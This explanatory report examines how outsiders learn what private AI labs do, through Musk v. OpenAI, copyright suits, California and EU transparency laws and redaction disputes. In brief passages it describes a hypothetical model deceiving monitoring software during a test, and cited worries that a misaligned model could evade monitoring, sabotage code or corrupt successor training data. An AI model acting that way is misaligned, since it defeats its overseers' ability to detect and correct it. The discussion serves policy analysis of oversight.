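# How outsiders learn what private AI labs are doing, and what a state-owned lab would disclose

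## What private AI labs can keep secret, and how to judge a channel

A private AI lab develops artificial intelligence and belongs to private shareholders or a non-profit, not to a state. A lab that sells shares on a stock exchange still counts as private. The best-known private labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies build many of the world's frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and their staff know far more about those models than anyone else.

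Outsiders learn what lab staff know through a few channels: lawsuits, share offerings, employees who talk, transparency laws, and documents that labs choose to publish. The main cases are Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Anthropic's prospectus, the transparency laws of California and the European Union, and a 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Apertus, a Swiss public AI project, give some idea of what a state-owned lab would disclose.

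### What outsiders want to know

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Authors want to know whether a lab copied their books. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, gives other reasons to ask what the data contains and where it came from: it may include images of child sexual abuse, an attacker may have planted something in it, or one lab may hold an exclusive licence that shuts out its rivals. The report draws on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in 2024 scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. The developers averaged 32% on the sources of their data, 47% on risks, 31% on their measures against those risks and 15% on what happens once people use the models. These scores are a rough guide at best, because they date from before California's and the EU's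 disclosure duties took effect and rest on reports that the developers submitted.

The widest gap now probably concerns models that a lab uses but has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely. The sources are anonymous, but one part of their account has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

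According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public has limited knowledge of how labs build, test and safeguard their most advanced models, particularly those that only the developer uses. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose how long a model works without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who inside the company has access. They worry that a model with hidden faults, if used for AI research, could slip weaknesses into code or corrupt the data that trains its successor.

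To judge test results, outsiders also need to know how long the testers had with the model, who paid them, and what the lab let them say. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies investigating such incidents in September 2026. The most important part of security is protecting a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. A lab that is short of cash has a reason to release early, and Mills found employees who feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Outsiders rarely see the votes, board seats and contracts that determine whether anyone could stop those executives.

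### Why a lab may keep quiet

In the United States, the public has no general right to see a company's records, because freedom-of-information laws apply to government bodies. A private lab has to disclose only what a specific statute, court order or contract requires.

Trade-secret law goes further and lets the lab act against people who pass information on. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A training method easily qualifies, and a record of failed experiments might too, since it would spare a rival the cost of repeating them. The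 owner does not have to register anything, and the definition itself contains no exception for information that would make the public safer.

A rival who arrives at the same method independently, or by taking a product apart, has done nothing wrong. But the "improper means" of getting a secret include breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and confidentiality agreements create that duty. Employees, contractors, investors and visiting testers commonly sign one before they see anything, so a person who then talks may face a claim for misappropriation as well as one for breach of contract. Theft of trade secrets for gain is also a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives a maximum of ten years in prison for an individual. An employee with a safety concern and nothing to sell probably has more to fear from a civil suit than from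 prosecution.

None of this automatically defeats a statute that orders publication, although xAI has argued that it should. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the trade-secret argument as too abstract, because xAI needed to show that what the law would make it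 disclose qualified as a trade secret. The dispute has since gone to a federal appeals court, where Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a brief opposing xAI, which argues that large technology companies "gatekeep" information about their systems. It remains open whether a better-documented claim would succeed.

### The argument over secrecy

Labs defend secrecy partly on grounds of competition, as Anthropic did in December 2026. The research organisation METR had examined Anthropic's internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and its report appeared with redactions. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing passages were commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a business reason,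 but it can also be a safety reason, because a faster race leaves less time for precautions. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

The other reasons for secrecy are security and preventing misuse. A detailed description of how a lab monitors its models would help an intruder. Charnock and colleagues add that it could help a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, evade the monitoring. A test report that reproduced a model's advice on making a pathogen would itself be dangerous. These are good reasons to withhold details, but much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a safeguard failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly says that developers can describe general risks openly, especially risks already seen in other models, but should report specific vulnerabilities first to the people who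 can fix them.

Critics reply that the same rules hide failures. An outsider cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a valuable recipe or an embarrassing mistake, and some hide both. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a tester needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

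Companies in older industries have publicly cast doubt on what their own research showed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking did harm, while in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits brought the evidence out decades later. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The comparison with AI holds only in part, because heads of AI labs often talk publicly about catastrophic danger, whereas tobacco executives did not talk that way about cancer. A lab has more reason to keep quiet about a specific failure on a specific date than about danger in general.

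A lab that must publish whatever it finds may not look as hard, a drawback of forced publication that Charnock and colleagues take from METR.

### Public and restricted disclosure

Much of this quarrel changes shape once one asks who would see the information. Public disclosure puts it where anyone can read it. Restricted disclosure gives it to a regulator, a court, an investor or an outside tester who may not be free to pass it on. These recipients can do very different things with it. A regulator can open an inquiry or seek a fine. A judge can decide a case on the strength of documents and still seal them, which keeps them out of the public file. An investor can refuse to put in money and usually has no duty to warn anybody. (A prospectus is different: the company writes it for investors, but anyone may read it.)

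Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, relied on this distinction in replying to Anthropic the same day. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Byrne also complained that Anthropic's reasoning fed the suspicion that labs put competition before public safety. A confidential copy would let MPs judge the evidence for themselves, though voters would still have to trust the MPs' account of it.

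California's legislature chose restricted disclosure for risk assessments of the models that labs use internally. An earlier version of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, would have made labs publish these assessments. Lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Large labs now send summaries of the assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

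A confidential report can include far more detail than a public one, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs produce both. But the usefulness of a confidential report depends on what the recipient does with it. An understaffed office may file it and do nothing, and few outsiders would know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and concludes that policy should often put public disclosure first.

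### Six questions for any channel

1. Who triggers it? It may be the lab, but it may also be a rival with a lawyer or one employee with a bad conscience.
2. Is the disclosure compelled, meaning that a court, regulator or statute requires it? A lab can simply stop a voluntary one. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.
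3. Who receives the information, and may they repeat it?
4. What subjects does it reach? Rules written for investors bring out a company's finances and may pass over a worrying test result altogether.
5. How late does it arrive? News of a fault that comes after a model's release can still help to assign blame, but the chance to delay the release has gone.
6. What happens if the statement is false? Penalties run from prosecution down to nothing, and even a severe one deters little if no outsider is in a position to discover the falsehood.

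An invented case shows how much the answers differ. A large lab in California gives an unreleased model a routine programming test. The model deceives the monitoring software about some of its actions, and engineers discover this a week later. Nobody is harmed, and the lab fixes the fault.

| | Lab's own published report on the model | Incident report to California | Lawsuit | Share prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
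| Who triggers it? | The lab | The lab, if it judges that the failure meets the legal definition | Someone who sues over a related matter | The lab, by deciding to sell shares to the public |
| Compelled? | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, yes; an account of this failure, generally no | Yes | Yes, if the failure is relevant to the case | Yes, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important |
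| Who receives it? | Everyone | A state office | The opposing side; the public only if the papers enter the open court file | Everyone |
| What comes out? | The lab's account | The date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies | Possibly the original emails and logs | Perhaps a sentence about risk |
| How late? | On release of the model, or never | Within 15 days of discovery | Often years | Whenever the lab sells shares |
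| If it is false? | A civil penalty, if it misleads about catastrophic risk | The same | Court sanctions, or prosecution for lying under oath | Suits by investors and action by the securities regulator |

An employee might contact a reporter on the afternoon of the discovery, with either the actual logs or only a rumour. The employee would face the legal risks that come with a confidentiality agreement.

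SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents to California. A model's deception of its developer counts as one only if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A programming test is not designed to provoke deception, so a lab whose model deceives it during one has to decide, at first alone, whether the risk has materially increased. If it decides that it has, state officials get a report that is exempt from the state's public-records law, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

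## Musk v. OpenAI: what a lawsuit forced into the open

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, launched a competing lab, xAI, in 2023, and began suing OpenAI in 2024. In August of that year he filed the suit that went to trial, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Musk alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had exploited his good intentions to get his money and then turned a charity into a business. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, accusing it of helping them.

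In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let four claims against OpenAI go forward: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty, even without meaning to) and unjust enrichment (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). Most of the evidence is about what OpenAI's founders had told Musk and what they privately intended, because the claims depended heavily on both.

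### From a private file to the public record

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. In federal court, material is relevant if it bears on a claim or a defence, and a request must also be proportionate to the needs of the case. Neither side has to hand over privileged material, chiefly confidential exchanges with lawyers. A lab generally does have to hand over trade secrets that bear on the dispute, though the court can restrict who sees them.

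The parties disagreed about which documents were relevant. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, long after the founders' negotiations with Musk. In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled discovery disputes, ruled that documents about the dismissal were still relevant and ordered OpenAI to produce them, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). He also let Musk look into alleged conflicts of interest. A ruling earlier that month also opened Musk's work email at his other companies to discovery, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) later cited it when it reached the same conclusion in a different case.

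A relevant document may remain undisclosed if nobody knows to ask for it. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, under oath in a pretrial deposition. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo criticising Brockman, in addition to a longer one about Altman, and that his lawyers had a copy. The partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* ends with the lawyers arguing about the Brockman memo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said his side had learned only that day that Sutskever possessed it. Sutskever's lawyer answered that Musk's side had long known the memo existed and had never requested it.

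Hixson sided with Musk. He wrote that the public had known only that the "Brockman memo" was self-deleting, so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think they could get it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that he also ordered a second deposition about Sutskever's financial stake in OpenAI. Musk then asked for contempt proceedings against Sutskever. According to CTech, Hixson refused because his order had set no firm deadline, and gave Sutskever until 5 November. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reports that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order at the end of October, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before it dismissed Altman.

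It took a deposition, two judges and about a month just for Musk's lawyers to be allowed to read one memo. A protective order limits who may see what the parties exchange. Sutskever's lawyers had designated his deposition "attorneys' eyes only", which normally means that even the client who is suing can't see it. They kept the marked copy of his memo about Altman, and the other lawyers had agreed to return theirs within three days. When one of Molo's questions touched on protected material, lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected at once and he withdrew it.

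A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer attaches it to a motion to support an argument. If a protective order covers the document, the lawyer first files it under seal, and whoever wants it to stay sealed has to give the judge a reason. In the federal courts of the western states, papers attached to a motion that could decide the case carry a strong presumption of public access, which a party needs compelling reasons to overcome. The presumption is weaker for papers attached to a discovery dispute.

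That difference probably mattered here. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case without a trial, a motion that gives both sides reason to file their best evidence. Thousands of pages were unsealed in January 2026. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that the unsealed filings also contained passages from Brockman's diary and his sworn testimony about it. On 15 January Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial and quoted one of Brockman's private notes in her ruling, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With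 Musk* (Bloomberg, 2026).

The material became public much faster at trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. It also told the parties to confer about sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents, so commercial secrets still had some chance of protection. Opening statements came in the last week of April, and from 4 May anyone could listen to live audio of the proceedings but not record it, according to the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial*.

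The daily deadline applied only to exhibits that Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted, and she excluded a good deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. It also excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and the social media posts in which a former executive gave reasons for leaving in 2024. Her grounds were mostly hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts) and the risk of a trial within the trial. Excluding a document keeps it from the jury but does not make it secret, and some of these documents were press releases.

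In the same order, she rejected most of the sealing requests tied to a dispute over Musk's private life and let him black out a single sentence. She let Microsoft seal parts of an expert's deposition that came up in a dispute over his family litigation. She put off a decision on competitively sensitive passages in another expert's testimony because the parties were still negotiating.

### The founders' correspondence and Brockman's diary

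The early emails are about how to design a lab. In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that researchers get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, so that their financial reward would not depend on what they built. He also thought that whoever ran the team should probably not sit on its governing board. Musk agreed to everything, but Altman later both ran OpenAI and sat on its board.

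By 2017 the founders worried that donations would never pay for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. They discussed adding a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. Altman testified that Musk wanted control only for the early days but would not sign a contract limiting it. When Musk was asked what would happen to that control if he died, he said something about passing it to his children, according to Altman's account in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

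Brockman's notes from that autumn did the most damage to OpenAI. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit structure. In November Brockman wrote to himself that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" here means a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). In another entry from that year, which the newspaper The Republic quotes from court filings, he mused about becoming a billionaire and considered a switch to a for-profit: "Making the money for us sounds great and all".

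OpenAI responded the day after the ruling. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), it accused Musk of cherry-picking from the diary and printed longer extracts beside the passages his lawyers had used. The accusation is plainly fair on one point. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". But the fuller notes of that call show he was open to a for-profit structure, because in them he is working out how to move from a non-profit to something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company).

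The context helps OpenAI less with the diary. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's remark that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever were weighing Musk's demand that they commit to the non-profit, thought it would be deceptive to accept and convert later, and so never accepted. That is a reasonable reading of the passage, but the longer extract also contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out". In the filing, Brockman appears to concede that they were not honest with Musk about still wanting a for-profit, but his sentence continues "just without him". The longer extract would probably not win over a reader who already distrusted OpenAI.

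OpenAI disclosed more in its reply, without a court order. It said that Musk had asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving program, that he later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and that in January 2018 the founders were planning to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency. OpenAI would normally keep its founders' quarrels private, but it had a reason to publish more of them once Musk had published some.

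### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Sutskever's memo about Altman was 52 pages long. He testified that independent directors had asked him for it and that he sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. On the first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever said he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year and was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

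OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew what it claimed. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, as did the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard that from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. Nor had he asked Brockman about a claim that Brockman had essentially lost an earlier job in the same way, and he said it "didn't occur" to him to do so. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called the board inexperienced and its process rushed. The memo is therefore much better evidence of what the directors read before they acted than of what Altman did.

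Eddy's questions also brought out merger talks between two leading labs, which had little to do with promises to Musk. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI's board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that he could not name. This account rests on his memory two years later, and he did not know which side had approached the other.

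Journalists had already reported much of the story of Altman's dismissal. The deposition gave readers a chance to check that reporting, which they rarely get when an article is based on unnamed sources. Eddy read Sutskever two sentences from a *Wall Street Journal* article of March 2025. Sutskever confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for the board to change. He corrected the second, that he had expected employees to cheer when Altman left, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

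At trial, lawyers questioned Altman mainly about his honesty. Former directors testified that the board had removed him because it doubted his honesty and he resisted its oversight. Murati said by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers also pressed him on OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he holds a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

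The figures on personal wealth were harder to dispute. Brockman testified at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In October, Sutskever had followed his lawyer's instruction not to say what his own stake was worth. Hixson then ordered a second deposition, and by January, Heath notes, it was public that Sutskever had held $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman. These figures matter for judging whether OpenAI's leaders could put caution before profit, but no law then required the company to publish them.

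Some of what emerged was only gossip. Fortune (2026) quotes a February 2023 text message in which Altman called Musk his hero and complained that Musk's public attacks hurt him.

### Safety at the margins

The clearest glimpse of OpenAI's safety practice comes from a section of Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review models before release. In the section's title, Sutskever accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the board. Eddy asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the review. He did not know, so his testimony leaves open whether OpenAI skipped it. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had once thought he knew, but only from what others had told him.

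Musk's lawyers called an expert on AI safety, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI tried to exclude him altogether. In her second pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of his four opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue general AI despite those risks. She barred the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction without adopting them as his own, and she thought the danger of unfair prejudice far outweighed what the jury could learn from them.

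That restriction mattered less than it might seem, because Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. Even if he had been allowed to give all four opinions, he would have told the jury about AI in general. On the stand he listed dangers from discrimination to chatbot users' psychosis and warned of a "winner take all" contest between companies (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Anyone could have learned as much from his published work. Outsiders still lack an expert who has gone through OpenAI's internal test records and can speak about them under oath.

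Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers before the jury came in, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. Her limit on the case is legally sensible, because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken commitments to a donor. Musk's lawyers could perhaps have argued that careless safety work was itself a breach of the mission he had funded. OpenAI's safety records would then have been much more relevant, but Musk would also have faced awkward questions about xAI's.

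### The verdict

Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed his claims.

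The jury needed to answer only two of the eight questions on its form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. An appeal would ordinarily rely on the existing record and reveal nothing new, unless it led to another trial.

The diary extracts and depositions stayed public after the defeat, so anyone who wanted information and did not care who won lost very little. But the public got no finding on what those records prove. One reporter covering the trial, in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), had seen no smoking gun after two weeks of testimony. The judge said that the case came down to whom the jurors believed, but the jurors never had to say.

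### Is a lawsuit a good way to open up a lab?

The way a lawsuit obtains information is a strong argument for litigation. Musk's lawyers could name a particular document, get a judge to order its production, and question its author under oath, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. By contrast, OpenAI itself commissioned WilmerHale's inquiry into the same dismissal and announced the results in a press release. The lawsuit revealed the accusation, who made it, and the weak points in that person's evidence. A leaked copy of the memo would have come without cross-examination, but in the lawsuit OpenAI's own lawyer brought out those weak points, which is an advantage of a process with two opposing sides.

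The lawsuit was a limited source of information about OpenAI because nobody in the courtroom had the job of finding out what the public most needed to know. Musk wanted proof of broken promises, and OpenAI wanted proof that he had agreed to the change or had known about it for years. The lawyers therefore examined the events of 2017 in detail and hardly touched on the models that OpenAI was building in 2026. Someone worried about an unreleased model would have learned almost nothing from three weeks of testimony. A different suit, such as one over an injury that a model had caused, might bring out test results and internal warnings, but somebody would first have to be hurt or at least have a legal claim.

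The delay is nearly as serious a problem. Brockman's notes were eight years old when they became public, and the memo about Altman was more than two years old. By then GPT-4 Turbo was long out of date, but most of the people in charge were still there, and investors and regulators can learn something about their character from evidence that old.

Musk's ownership of a rival lab had both advantages and drawbacks for disclosure. The diary entry's wording doesn't depend on who requested it, and Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI question Musk about xAI because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue. Few people without a fortune could have paid for the lawsuit, in which Russell alone charged $5,000 an hour. But a rival chooses what to quote, as the call notes show. A court also has good reason to be wary of giving one lab's technical secrets to the owner of another, so the plaintiff who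 can best afford to investigate a lab may be the one from whom a judge most needs to protect its methods.

Much still stayed hidden. Sutskever's lawyer cut off deposition questions that touched on legal advice, and the posted transcript is missing pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. Papers that the parties exchange but never file normally stay private for good. If the parties had settled in the autumn of 2025, much of the January material might also have stayed under seal.

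Executives who have watched lawyers read out Brockman's diary may also decide to write less down, which would leave less for the next plaintiff or regulator to find. Nobody can measure this effect yet. Sutskever had already used disappearing email in 2023 because he feared a leak. The law limits this, since a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a diary.

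Copyright plaintiffs in New York have also won access to evidence from Musk's case. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted their request for Brockman's journal, which they knew of through that case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Three days after the Oakland verdict, MLex (2026) reported that the same judge had also ordered OpenAI to give them the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Nadella.

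## Other lawsuits: training data, chat logs and motions to unseal

Unlike the lawyers in Musk's case, lawyers in copyright cases have to examine what the models were trained on. An author who sues a lab must show that the lab copied their work. The lab usually answers that the copying was fair use, a defence in US law that depends largely on why the work was copied and whether the copying hurts the market for it. Both sides need evidence about what a model was trained on and what it produces.

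### How the labs got their books

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Ten months later, the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company had built its library, based largely on the company's own messages and testimony. In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another pirate site, PiLiMi. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

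Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books, though it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic valued well-edited prose because customers wanted Claude to write well, and its engineers tested how different selections of books affected a model.

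The exact selections are close to a trade secret. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, but took it back in April 2025. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have offered such evidence without a court order, and he held the missing evidence against the company. Readers of his ruling therefore learn that parts of the pirated collections were used to train some models, but not which books were used for which version of Claude. He decided that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

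Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Meta in a similar suit, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta had also downloaded LibGen. Internal messages made public during the case indicated that staff got approval to use it after raising the question with "MZ", Mark Zuckerberg. Chhabria had refused to seal much of this material because he thought Meta mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. The authors lost because they had little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but the messages stayed public.

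Details of OpenAI's use of LibGen are coming out more slowly. OpenAI deleted its LibGen data, and the authors suing it in New York want to know why. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery there, ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November she extended the order to its in-house lawyers' communications. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) explains that the messages might show wilful infringement, which carries higher damages. The authors' *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI downloaded millions of books without paying, but the public version blacks out how many came from LibGen.

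### What Anthropic's settlement left untried

Alsup had planned a trial over the pirated library, but in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The most embarrassing facts were already in Alsup's ruling, which the settlement left in place. But no jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully, and no lawyer questioned Mann or Amodei in open court.

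In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. Alsup had found that parts of both went into training some models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. The assurance does not mention Books3. It may well be true, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it, because the judge approved the settlement without testing the claim, as a trial might have done.

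Martínez-Olguín repeated Alsup's view that each side knew "the true universe of facts" reasonably well when it settled. The public knew less, because some filings stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline for authors to object to the settlement or leave it. Two authors complained about the short notice, and she answered that the published rulings had told them enough. Another asked her to make the parties go to trial, but she refused because the authors might lose or wait years for appeals to end. Those reasons are sound for people who are owed money, but they leave out what the public might have learned from a trial.

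The settlement produced one useful disclosure, a list of 482,460 books that Anthropic had downloaded. The list is far from complete because it leaves out books without a timely US copyright registration. Authors kept the right to sue over what Claude writes and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, and a new suit would bring new discovery. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the settlement. If an appeal succeeds, there could still be a trial.

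### Inspecting training data in a locked room

Training data is too large to email and too valuable for a lab to hand over, so the other side's experts usually have to travel to inspect it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, other publishers followed, and OpenAI agreed to let them inspect the data under negotiated rules. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could run their own searches on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang accepted the idea. The training data summaries that the EU requires labs to publish are far less detailed, but anyone can read them.

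In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers say that they had to send software before the visits, that OpenAI refused to install some of it, and that they counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. Both sides agree that the publishers' experts lost work on a machine they did not control. The publishers say OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from it in November 2024. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times had requested a change to the machine, that this wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

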